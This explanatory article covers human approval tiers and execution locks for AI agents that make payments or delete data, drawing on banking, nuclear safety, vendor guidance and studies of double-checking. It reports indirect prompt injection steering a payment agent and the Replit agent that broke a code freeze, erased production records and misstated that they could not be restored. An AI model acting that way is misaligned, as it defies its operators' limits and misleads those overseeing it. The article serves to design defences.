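# Human sign-off and single-execution controls for high-stakes AI actions

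## What human sign-off and execution locks are for

Human sign-off and single-execution controls are two safeguards for actions that an AI agent takes on behalf of an organisation. An agent here is a program built on a language model that can call other software to move money, change databases or publish text. A sign-off requirement means that a named person must approve an action before it runs. Organisations can require sign-off for large payments, deletions of production data or public announcements, and let routine actions run without approval. A single-execution control ensures that an approved action takes effect no more than once, even when software repeats a request, a process restarts or two copies of the agent run at the same time. Sign-off comes from banking and the handling of nuclear weapons, and single execution comes from the study of computer programs that share data.

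### One payment, two failures

A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches them to purchase orders and proposes payments. One day it proposes paying $250,000 to a maker of machine parts. It cannot send the money itself because the bank credentials are held outside the agent by an execution gateway, which sends only payments that the right people have approved.

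A signer is a person entitled to approve or reject a proposed action. Here the signers are the finance manager and the finance director, and the agent that proposes the payment can never be one. In *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, a field reading "approved=true" in the agent's own output authorises nothing, because an attacker who controls the agent can write it too. The company uses a two-signer scheme, which needs approvals from two different people, so the finance manager cannot approve the payment twice. The signers are protecting the exposure, which is the money, data, service or reputation that an action puts at risk once it takes effect. For this payment, the exposure looks like $250,000.

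Now suppose the payment should not go out at all. A fraudster has emailed the company false bank details for the supplier, and the agent has copied the new account number into its proposal. The invoice is real and the amount is right. If both signers approve, the bank will follow the instructions and make a single $250,000 payment to the fraudster.

Citigroup made an honest mistake of this kind on a much larger scale. In August 2020 it meant to pay $7.8 million of interest to Revlon's lenders but instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). Some lenders returned the money, but Citigroup had to wait for an appeals court ruling in September 2022 to recover about $500 million. An execution lock that prevented a repeat transfer would not have helped, because the first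 transfer was already wrong.

In the other failure, the payment is correct. The goods arrived, the account is the supplier's, and both signers have good reasons to approve the $250,000 owed. The gateway sends the instruction and the bank debits the money, but the connection drops before the bank's reply arrives. Thirty seconds later the gateway has an unknown outcome, which means that after a timeout or error the sender cannot tell whether the action took effect. The gateway tries again, the bank treats the repeat as a new instruction, and a total of $500,000 leaves the account, twice the amount shown on the signers' screens.

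The company wants a guarantee that the payment happens at most once, so that the supplier receives either $250,000 or nothing. Somebody still has to find out whether the payment went through. One common tool for preventing a second payment is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with a request so that the receiving service carries out repeats of it only once. If the gateway attaches the label "invoice-4417" to both attempts, and the bank supports such labels, the bank recognises the repeat and does not pay again.

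Duplicates can also arise without a retry. If the company runs two copies of the agent for reliability, both may find the approved payment waiting and ask for it to be sent. A singleton execution lock is a shared record that lets only one running instance of an agent or job act at a time. The copy that takes the record handles the payment, while the other finds it taken and waits. Both keys and locks can fail, and a lock alone doesn't prevent duplicates when a single copy retries.

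### Why neither control replaces the other

Signers decide whether the payment may happen, and the execution control limits how many times it happens. More signers do not help with the retry. A third signer would read the same invoice and correctly approve it, and the retry happens after the last signature, on the connection between the gateway and the bank, which no signer monitors.

Some invented but not absurd rates make the separation visible. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments of $250,000 each. Ten of them are wrong, and signers, where there are any, catch nine of the ten and never refuse a correct one. One payment in every 200 that the gateway sends loses its reply after the bank has paid, and the gateway sends it again. No money ever comes back. The expected losses are then:

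| Controls in place | Wrong payments | Second copies of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2,500,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Sign-off only | $250,000 | $1,238,750 |
| Single execution only | $2,500,000 | $0 |
| Both | $250,000 | $0 |

If the company's signers improve enough to catch 99 wrong payments in 100, the loss in the sign-off row falls from $250,000 to $25,000. The loss from second copies falls by only about $1,100, to $1,237,625, because slightly fewer bad payments are left to duplicate. Perfecting the execution control would be just as ineffective against the loss from wrong payments. A decent supplier will usually return an overpayment, so the table probably overstates the loss from duplicates, but this doesn't change which control prevents it.

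He and Yu's tests show the same split in working software. Their gateway grants single-use permissions. In one test, 6,560 simultaneous attempts were made to claim 82 permissions, and exactly 82 succeeded, one per permission. In another, 32 simultaneous calls produced a single effect, and a retry after a lost response sent nothing further to the target. But when they deliberately gave the gateway a permissive policy, it authorised a harmful action. He and Yu were testing their own design on one workstation against a mock target, so the results are evidence that the logic holds, not that a real bank's system would behave this way. This limitation hardly affects the point about permissive policy, since a better gateway would also have sent the harmful action.

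An execution control can only detect repeats of something it already identifies as one action. As He and Yu note, their gateway does not recognise two permissions issued separately for the same business action as duplicates. Suppose the supplier emails invoice 4417 and also uploads it to a portal, and the agent turns the two copies into two proposals. If the signers approve both, the gateway will carry out each one once, and the supplier will get $500,000. A person or a rule that compares the proposals has to catch that kind of duplicate before or during sign-off.

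### Where the two controls come from

Ross Anderson's *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, credits banking and bookkeeping with pioneering dual control, which bankers also call the "four eyes" principle. The chapter traces it to double-entry records, which survive from twelfth-century Cairo. A firm enters each transaction in two books, as a credit in one and a debit in the other. In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the books, so most frauds needed two people to collude.

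Anderson distinguishes two ways of dividing a duty. In dual control, two or more people act together to authorise one transaction. His civilian example is a bank guarantee, which no single manager should be able to issue. In functional separation, people do complementary jobs on the same transaction, as in corporate purchasing. A line manager decides to buy, a purchasing clerk raises the order, and a store clerk records when the goods arrive. An accounts clerk then checks the invoice against the order and the stores receipt and prepares a cheque, which the accounts manager signs.

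This chain matters for the supplier payment because an agent that reads invoices, matches them to orders and drafts payments has taken over the accounts clerk's job, and some companies will be tempted to give it the purchasing clerk's job too. Each role the agent takes over removes a person who might have noticed a problem. A company that automates the chain and keeps only the final signature may believe it has kept its old control, but the signers now have to do the checking that several people used to do before a payment reached them.

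In 1987 the computer scientist Dave Clark and the accountant Dave Wilson published a formal model of how bookkeeping systems protect the integrity of their records. Anderson points out that a system with dual control has to keep state, since it must record which transactions have one manager's approval and are waiting for another's. He adds that the model keeps the books in balance but does not stop anyone from paying cash into the wrong account.

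The strictest form of the idea was developed for nuclear weapons. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, proposed putting locks on the weapons. A first-person recollection (apparently Iklé's own) quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* says the study also recommended always having two people in charge of critical controls. The recollection is weak evidence of who thought of the rule, but the current American version is documented in the U.S. Air Force's instruction on nuclear surety, *DAFI91-101* (2020), which describes the "two-person concept" as a way to minimise and detect chances for a lone individual to perform an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure.

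The instruction requires each member of the team to know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect a wrong step promptly, and act at once to stop it. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. Applied to the $250,000 payment, the same standard would rule out a second signer who has never seen a supplier contract and cannot tell a normal invoice from a strange one.

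Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), from the same textbook, describes the best example in this history of why a second opinion matters and a good example of why not to trust the number of checks. In the first, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Its captain believed war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. The three senior officers on board all had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

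In 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded a plane with six missiles carrying live nuclear warheads, and the plane flew them to Louisiana. Several required checks should have prevented this. Handlers worked from an out-of-date schedule, and the ground crew neither waited for the inspection to finish nor looked through the glass portholes that would have shown live warheads. The control centre did not check the identification numbers that the driver called in, and the navigator did not look at the wing with the live missiles. By Anderson's arithmetic, if five people each miss an error one time in ten and fail independently, all five should miss it one time in 100,000. If each relaxes because the others are checking, the true rate can be much closer to one in ten.

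Software companies later applied the idea to their own machines. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) reports that two-party control is widely used within major technology companies, though it names none, and urges AI developers to adopt it too. In the pattern it describes, nobody has permanent access to critical production systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason, and receives it for a limited time. The coworker approves a period of access rather than a particular action, so the engineer could run the same deletion or payment script twice under the same approval.

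Execution locks have a separate origin from human sign-off. They come from mutual exclusion, a computer science technique that lets only one program at a time run a sensitive section of code. Without it, two programs that update one balance at the same moment can corrupt it. Each reads $1,000,000, subtracts $250,000, and writes back $750,000, although $500,000 has gone out. In 1965, Edsger Dijkstra published a solution for any number of programs. He assumed that the computers shared a memory and that a program entering the sensitive section would also leave it. A payment agent can crash halfway through and shares no memory with the bank, so modern execution locks need extra mechanisms.

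### What changes when an AI agent makes the proposals

The obvious difference between a clerk and an agent is speed. Suppose a clerk prepares 20 payments a day and a careful check takes a signer five minutes. Checking then takes each signer 100 minutes a day. An agent that prepares 20 payments an hour produces 160 in an eight-hour day, and checking those as carefully would take each signer more than 13 hours. Unless the company chooses what to give up, signers will probably check less carefully.

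Wrong proposals also become harder to spot. When a human clerk submits a doubtful payment, a missing document or a vague answer often reveals the problem. A language model can justify a bad payment as fluently as a good one, so a convincing explanation is little evidence that the payment is sound. Attackers can exploit this. He and Yu describe indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a ticket, a log or a tool's response. The agent still logs in with its proper identity, but it now works for the attacker. In the supplier example, the fraudulent email can supply both the false account number and an explanation for it, such as that the supplier changed banks last month. A signer who reads only the agent's summary cannot independently check either.

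Retries also multiply, partly because several layers of software may each retry independently. The network library might make three attempts at each request, the job queue might run the job three times, and the agent might respond to a timeout by restarting the task, for up to three attempts in all. In the worst case, one payment produces 27 requests. If every request reached the bank, every reply was lost and nothing removed the duplicates, the company would have sent $6.75 million. The agent's own retries are harder to catch because it may write each request afresh, with a new label or a slightly different description, which leaves the bank no reason to treat it as a repeat.

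Finally, a second copy of an agent can start in seconds, often without anyone deciding to start it, because the hosting software replaces a copy that seems to have stopped responding but is only slow. Both copies may then hold the same valid approval for the $250,000. Among the basic failure cases listed by He and Yu is one in which two tasks present the same permission at the same moment. Both can pass separate gateway checks unless those checks share a record of the permission's use.

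## Deciding which actions need a signature

A company running an AI agent first has to decide which of the agent's actions to hold for approval. It can do this by listing every effect the agent can cause, rating each one, and assigning it to one of five tiers. Actions in the first tier run without notice or signature. Actions in the second run while somebody is notified. The third tier requires one signature, and the fourth requires two. The fifth is for actions the company never allows. The company should repeat the exercise whenever the agent gets a new tool.

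### Listing and rating the effects

The list should name effects rather than tools, because one tool can have many effects. An agent with a payment tool can only make payments, but one with a browser can also publish, delete and accept contracts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that an agent with a computer and a browser can take any action that a person could take with them. Since nobody can list all those actions, the company can instead list the effects it will permit for such an agent and have the gateway refuse everything else. IMDA recommends refusing any new action by default if it has no approval policy.

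A list of tools that need sign-off can miss a dangerous action, as a case in UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* shows. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, was working on a project for the business community SaaStr. Although its instructions repeatedly declared a code freeze, the agent ran a routine database command that erased live records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The command would look ordinary on a list of tools, but a list of effects would have included "erase customer records". The agent then claimed the damage was irreversible, but a restore worked, so engineers should judge what is reversible without relying on the agent's account.

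Each effect then needs four ratings. For size of loss, the company should use the largest amount that the agent's credentials allow, since the worst payment could be far larger than a typical one. Reversibility depends on what follows the action. IMDA contrasts a meeting, which an agent can reschedule, with an email to an outside party, and warns that changes become hard to reverse once they trigger obligations such as a contract or a sale. Reach outside the organisation needs its own rating because a company can restore its own database but cannot take back an announcement that customers have read.

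According to IMDA's list of risk factors, an agent is more likely to make errors when it plans its own steps, when its task is complex, and when it reads material that outsiders control. An agent that takes invoices from a public mailbox should therefore get a worse rating than one that reads only the company's own catalogue, even if both use the same model.

Dayos, a business automation company whose practice IMDA describes, also asked whether a person could realistically review the action. If no available signer can tell a good database migration from a bad one, a signature adds delay and very little safety. The company would do better to narrow the action until somebody can judge it, or to prevent the agent from taking it.

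### Assigning a tier

The ratings lead to a tier through a few questions, in this order:

1. Does the agent need to cause this effect at all? If it doesn't, or if the effect would weaken the controls on the agent itself, the company never allows it and gives the gateway no credentials for it.
2. Could a single mistake cause a large loss that the company may be unable to reverse? The action needs two signatures.
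3. Does the action reach outsiders, or leave something that the company cannot fully undo? It needs one signature, unless the possible loss is too small to justify the review.
4. Could a mistake spread before anyone noticed it? The action runs, and a named person gets a notice.
5. Everything else runs alone.

For the agent that pays suppliers, the result might look like this, with invented ratings:

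| Effect | Largest loss | Can the company undo it? | Reaches outsiders? | Chance of error | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Minor | Yes | No | Moderate | Runs alone |
| Mark an invoice as disputed | A late payment | Yes | No | Moderate | Runs and notifies |
| Pay a known supplier $50 | $50 | Usually | Yes | 1% | Runs and notifies |
| Email a supplier about a late delivery | A damaged relationship | No | Yes | Moderate | One signature |
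| Pay a known supplier $250,000 | $250,000 | Sometimes | Yes | 0.1% | Two signatures |
| Change a supplier's bank details | All later payments to that supplier | Until the next payment | Not at first | High | Two signatures |
| Change the list of signers | No clear limit | Sometimes | No | Unknown | Never allowed |

The bank details row is the easiest to get wrong. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, so a company that sorts actions only by payment size would let the change run without a signature. If a fraudster had requested the change, their account number would be in the supplier record when the next genuine invoice arrived.

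A tier can also depend on the circumstances of a request. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a security page in AWS's guidance for designing agents on its cloud (the Agentic AI Lens), recommends combining the kind of action with signals such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. A $50 payment could usually run without a signature but need one if it is the fortieth in an hour. An amount threshold also needs a limit on the total paid, because an agent can split one large payment into many small ones.

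AWS advises using fixed rules for the final classification. A language model may suggest a rating, but if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, an attacker can use that text to get a low risk rating. In the supplier fraud, the email that explains away a new account number could also describe the change as routine.

### Where published schemes disagree

Amazon's guidance contains two different schemes. The security page lets an agent read without approval, but calls for one reviewer on low-risk writes and stricter approval of payments, deletions and external messages. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a reliability page in the same guidance, lets low-risk reversible actions run without approval and medium-risk actions run with a notice to the operator. It requires approval only for high-risk or irreversible actions.

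Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026 with eight financial and payments companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is aimed at agents that can, for example, start payments, submit trading orders or settle insurance claims. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how it works. Software first checks the agent's registered identity, then compares the proposed action with the institution's own rulebook. The action is then allowed, allowed under observation, referred to a person or refused, and the decision is logged.

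| Scheme | Runs without approval | Waits for a person | Refused or kept from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, security page | Reading | Low-risk writes (one reviewer); payments, deletions and external messages (stricter approval) | No separate tier |
| AWS, reliability page | Low-risk reversible actions; medium-risk actions, with a notice | High-risk or irreversible actions | Output that violates set policies |
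| UT Austin | Reading and local edits; reversible changes to shared work, with a notice | Emails, grades and deployments; irreversible or destructive actions (two people or an emergency override) | Requests that policy forbids |
| IMDA | Left to the organisation | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any that the user chooses | New actions with no approval policy |
| SAFR | Actions within the institution's rules, some under observation | Actions that the rules escalate | Actions that the rules deny |
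| Dayos | Password resets, access requests and status inquiries | Moderate changes, such as corrections to how two systems connect | Production deployments, security changes and permission changes |

The two AWS pages have different rules for small internal changes. If the agent corrects a typing error in a supplier's record, the security page requires a reviewer and the reliability page does not. UT Austin's table requires only a notice for reversible changes to shared work. Skipping review seems right for most records, because internal corrections are numerous and easy to reverse. It is wrong for any record that a later payment or deletion depends on, so a supplier's bank details belong in a higher tier than its postal address.

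The sources also disagree about messages to outsiders. IMDA lists sending communications, along with permanent deletion and payments, as irreversible actions that can need approval. UT Austin puts email one tier below irreversible destruction and requires a single exact approval. A second email can correct a mistake in the first, but it can't undo the leak of a customer list, so the content of the message should decide its tier. IMDA allows a similar distinction for payments, since one of its levels of autonomy requires approval only above a set amount.

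UT Austin's table has the clearest rule for permanent destruction. Two people must approve, or one person must use a "break-glass" path, an emergency override with stronger identity checks, fuller logging and a review afterwards. AWS leaves the choice between one reviewer, several reviewers or a separate approval channel to the company's risk policy. IMDA's list of checkpoints calls for human approval but doesn't specify the number of approvers. The two-person rule is a sensible starting point for a payments ledger or a customer database, but none of the schemes includes measurements showing that two signers prevented more losses than one.

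Dayos is stricter still about production deployments. Its agent does not perform them, while UT Austin's table allows them with one approval. Dayos says it will reconsider as safeguards improve. Its labels also show that sorting actions by ticket type risks creating categories that overlap. Access requests run automatically and permission changes are prohibited, but granting an access request usually changes somebody's permissions. Dayos must distinguish between the two more precisely than its labels suggest, and a company copying the scheme would have to do the same.

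SAFR cannot settle these disagreements, because each institution writes its own rulebook. A bank adopting it must still decide which payments go to a person. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. According to PYMNTS, MAS told parliament on 5 August that agents fall within its broader guidelines on AI risk, which it was still finalising.

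### What agent products hold and refuse

Tencent built tiers of approval into the defaults of CodeBuddy, a coding agent its engineers use. According to the account IMDA published, the agent can read files without approval but needs approval to edit files, fetch material from the network or run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project or for that command. Tencent also provides allow, ask and deny rules for external tools.

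AWS would restrict permanent approvals more tightly. It advises limiting each one to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and either excluding higher-risk operations or requiring periodic reconfirmation for them. It also warns against approving every future action of one type, since that removes human oversight from the whole class. CodeBuddy partly addresses this risk. If a developer has approved a command for fetching documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file, the software can prompt the developer again. This is weaker protection than never granting broad permission, because it depends on recognising the suspicious command.

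On Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, developers choose which actions wait for approval. A setting called user confirmation pauses a chosen function, shows the user its name and parameters, and asks the user to approve or reject it. Another setting, return of control, sends the proposed call to the developer's own application, which can check, change or reject it. AWS considers both settings better suited to cases where the person using the application is also the approver. They would be a poor fit for the $250,000 payment if the employee who asked for it could also confirm it. AWS recommends a separate workflow tool where reviewers have their own role.

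AWS gives the example of Kiro, a development tool with a supervised mode, in which a person reviews every action, and an autopilot mode with full autonomy. Choosing one mode for a whole session is cruder than deciding which actions need review, because the same session can contain a harmless edit and a destructive command.

Limits on an agent tend to be more reliable when they are enforced outside the model. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the maximum bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond those limits, whether a reasoning error or a malicious prompt caused it. This is the company's own description, which IMDA published as a case study, not a test. The design is still better than a written instruction,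 because agents may bypass or "forget" approval rules that exist only in a prompt, as IMDA warns in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent.

UT Austin points out that a product's confirmation screen is also useless for scheduled jobs and other unattended programs, because nobody is there to see it. For these programs, the developers have to build the hold into the gateway themselves.

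### When a signature is worth its cost

A company could avoid all this sorting by asking for a signature on every action. The objections are cost, delay and lost attention.

The cost is easy to test for a single action. A signature pays for itself when:

chance of error × loss × share of errors the signer catches > cost of review

If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, each error loses the full amount, and the signer catches 60% of errors, reviewing the $250,000 payment saves an average of 0.1% × $250,000 × 60% = $150. A five-minute check by a manager whose time costs $180 an hour costs $15, so the signature saves ten times what it costs.

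For a $50 payment with an error rate of 1%, the same review saves 1% × $50 × 60% = $0.30. Reviewing 1,000 such payments would cost $15,000 and save $300. The company would do better to let these payments go through and inspect a sample later, as Dayos does every two weeks with its automated tickets.

The same formula gives a rough threshold, which is the cost of review divided by the product of the error rate and the share of errors caught. With a $15 review and a 60% catch rate, a signature breaks even at $25,000 if the error rate is 0.1%, and at $2,500 if it is 1%. A company that sets one threshold for every kind of payment will therefore review too many of its reliable payments and too few of its error-prone ones. The formula should use the loss after recoveries and the error rate after automatic checks. If software compares each account number with the supplier's record and removes half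 of the wrong payments before a signer sees them, the value of the signature on the $250,000 payment falls from $150 to $75.

Human review can cost more than running the model. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for the model's own processing. The figure covers one kind of agent, and Pan's employer sells software to companies that build agents, but the finding still suggests that requiring approval for every action would be expensive.

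Besides taking the reviewer's time, a signature can cost money by delaying the action. Suppose the supplier offers a 2% discount for prompt payment, worth $5,000 on a $250,000 invoice. If waiting for a signer makes the company miss the discount on one payment in 20, the average cost is $250 per payment, more than the $150 that the signature saves. That is a reason to have another signer available rather than drop the signature. A request that the signers don't answer should never count as approved. AWS recommends setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action.

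Requiring a signature for every action also wears down signers' attention, so the 60% catch rate would probably fall as requests multiplied. Sorting actions by whether they need approval keeps the load manageable. Dayos automates 60% of its tickets, sends 30% to an engineer for approval and keeps 10% away from the agent. If the payment agent's 160 daily proposals were divided the same way, each signer would check 48 of them. At five minutes each, that would take four hours, compared with more than 13 hours for all 160.

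### Where the cost test fails

The test uses averages, so it can rule out a signature even when a single mistake would bankrupt the company. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly deleting a database, at a cost of $20 million. If reviewers catch 60% of such mistakes, a signature saves $12 on average, less than the $15 cost of the review. A company with $10 million in the bank should still require the signature, because the loss would put it out of business before the savings from skipped reviews could cover it. Companies should therefore set a maximum tolerable loss before applying the test, and require a signature for any action that could exceed it, whatever the average.

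The error rate is often a guess. After 300 payments without a mistake, it could still be as high as 1%, according to a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of clean trials to get a cautious upper limit. At that rate, the signature on a $250,000 payment is worth $1,500. A $15 review of that payment costs more than it is worth only if the error rate is below one in 10,000, and showing that would take about 30,000 payments without a mistake. Even that record would be weak evidence about an attacker who starts trying next month, or about a new model behind the same agent. The company should keep the signature until it has real evidence that the error rate is low.

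The calculation may leave out harm to people outside the company. If an agent wrongly rejects a good job applicant, the applicant loses a job, but the employer may never notice and will then count the loss as zero. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. The employer's own losses would be unlikely to justify that safeguard. IMDA also names final decisions in healthcare and law as candidates for human approval. In cases like these, the company has to put a value on the harm to outsiders or require a signature whatever the calculation shows.

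### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

When a face-recognition system picks the wrong person out of a crowd, that person faces questioning or exclusion, while the system's operator may suffer no harm. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, bars the organisation using such a system from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Someone who only countersigns a colleague's conclusion probably doesn't meet the requirement for separate verification.

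The rule covers only remote biometric identification, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* describes as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A stadium that uses cameras to find banned fans is a likely example. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act shows that the recital excludes one-to-one verification, so the rule does not cover an employee who unlocks a door by matching her own stored photograph. It also does not cover a $250,000 payment or a database deletion, so a company that wants two signers for those must require them itself.

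The two-person check need not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty, so this exception removes the check from some of the people who most need it.

The rule does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone its obligations for high-risk systems. The obligations for Annex III systems, which include remote biometric identification, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That is a delay of 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide. An organisation building such a system should check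 Article 14(5) in the amended Act before settling its design.

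## Choosing how many people sign, and who

The EU's rule for remote biometric identification requires two checkers. For payments and deletions, a company has to choose its own number, depending on why it wants extra signers. Another signer may catch an error that the first one missed, and also stops one dishonest employee, or one attacker with a stolen password, from approving a payment alone. Experiments on paired checking have tested only the first purpose, catching honest mistakes, and found less benefit than simple arithmetic would suggest. The case for using extra signers to prevent fraud rests mainly on logic and the long experience of banks.

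### What a second signer adds on paper

Suppose each signer catches 80% of bad requests and the two signers' mistakes are unrelated. Out of every 100 bad requests, the first signer misses 20 and the second catches 16 of those, so the pair catches 96%. The 80% is generous, since one measured catch rate, covered in the next section, was only 13.6%. Two signers at that rate would together catch about 25%.

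Some bad requests look sound to everybody. The supplier fraud is one of them if both signers see only the agent's summary. Suppose 10 in every 100 bad requests are like this. Each signer can still catch 80 of the 100, but all 80 are among the other 90, so each signer misses one in nine of those. The pair then misses the 10 that look sound and about one of the rest (90 × 1/9 × 1/9), so it catches about 89%. A third signer raises the figure to 89.9%, but adding more signers can't raise it above 90%. To do better, the company has to show at least one signer evidence that exposes the problem.

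The same thing happens with fraud. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any one signer's account. If the company requires two signatures and the takeovers are unrelated, the chance of losing both accounts is 0.01%. But the takeovers may well be related, because one phishing email can reach both signers and one administrator may be able to reset both passwords. If an attacker who has one account has a 10% chance of also getting the other, the risk rises to 0.1%, still a tenth of the risk with a single signer.

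Those figures assume that the honest signer refuses the fraudulent request. A dishonest manager can approve a false invoice and pass it to a colleague who approves whatever the manager approves. The fraud can then succeed with one dishonest signer and one inattentive one, so even protection against theft depends partly on how carefully signers check requests.

Extra signatures also cause delay. If each signer independently has a 90% chance of answering in time, a request that needs two signers has an 81% chance that both will answer in time. Naming a third signer and accepting any two raises the chance of getting enough answers to 97%. The table applies these assumptions to several schemes.

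| Scheme | Bad requests caught | Requests answered in time | Yearly chance that an attacker controls enough accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 90% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 80% | 99% | 2% |
| 2 of 2 | 96% | 81% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 96% | 97% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 99% | 0.001% |

The figures in the column of caught requests are correct only if a single refusal stops the request. If all three people in a 2 of 3 scheme review a request and two approvals override one refusal, a bad request gets through whenever at least two of them miss the problem, and the catch rate falls from 96% to about 90%. An agent that asks the next person after a refusal would produce this result without anyone intending it. The gateway should therefore treat a refusal as final until somebody has resolved the objection.

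Delay can easily cost more than errors. In the $250,000 payment example, suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong and a review costs $15. A second signer who raises the catch rate from 80% to 96% saves an average of $40 per payment (0.1% × $250,000 × 16%). If every late answer forfeits the supplier's $5,000 discount, the average loss per payment is $950 with a 2 of 2 scheme, $500 with a single signer and no deputy, and $140 with a 2 of 3 scheme. For most companies, 2 of 3 looks like the better starting point.

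### Whether pairs catch more in practice

The oldest of the experiments, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), compared two-person crews with people working alone, all monitoring a system with the help of automated advice. Crews were as likely as individuals to overlook a problem that the software had not flagged, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction when other information contradicted it. Training about these errors made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but did not help them notice unflagged problems.

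People may follow automated advice even when more reliable evidence contradicts it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a separate experiment in which 80 undergraduates worked alone on a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid, and they knew that it sometimes erred and that their gauges never did. The aid gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted. These participants followed about four of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. A signer who sees an agent's recommendation beside a supplier's record is in a similar position, although a finance director has more at stake than a student earning course credit.

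One reason pairs disappoint is what psychologists call social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when other people share it, especially when nobody can tell who did what. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured it with 36 participants in a simulated chemical plant control room. They could check each of 144 automated decisions against the raw data while doing two other jobs. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner was checking the same decisions and that only the team's result counted.

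People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, and people with a partner checked 85 each. Pairs covered an average of 125, counting every decision that at least one member fully checked. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but the experiment was small and could have missed a real gain of that size. If both partners had checked as much as a solo worker, and the decisions they missed were unrelated, they would have covered about 137. The automation never failed during the session, so Cymek and colleagues measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

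*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that included failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs did better.

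A 25% drop would cut each signer's catch rate from 80% to 60%, and two signers together would catch 84%. The second signature would then add four percentage points instead of 16. On the $250,000 payment, that is worth $10, less than the $15 the review costs.

Results are better, though, when signers work one after the other, as they often do. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments modelled on the reading of mammograms, in which people searched images for rare targets. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one inspecting after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone. Second inspectors who could see the marks spent less time searching, but their pairs still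 found more targets than individuals did.

The difference may come from the task. According to the theory that Cymek reviews, people loaf less on hard tasks because they expect their contribution to matter. A second look helps with a rare shadow on a scan, but one careful person can usually check a plant reading. Matching an invoice to an order seems closer to the plant reading, so a company has reason to be cautious about applying the more hopeful result.

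Pairs also raise more false alarms when neither person sees the other's findings. If each signer wrongly refuses 2% of good payments, two signers hold up about 39 of the 990 correct payments in a batch of 1,000, compared with 20 for a single signer. That is a lot of phone calls to catch at most ten wrong payments, but a call costs far less than losing $250,000.

The largest body of real-world practice is in hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before giving it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but in 92.5% of these cases one nurse shared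 information that could influence the other's check. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check.

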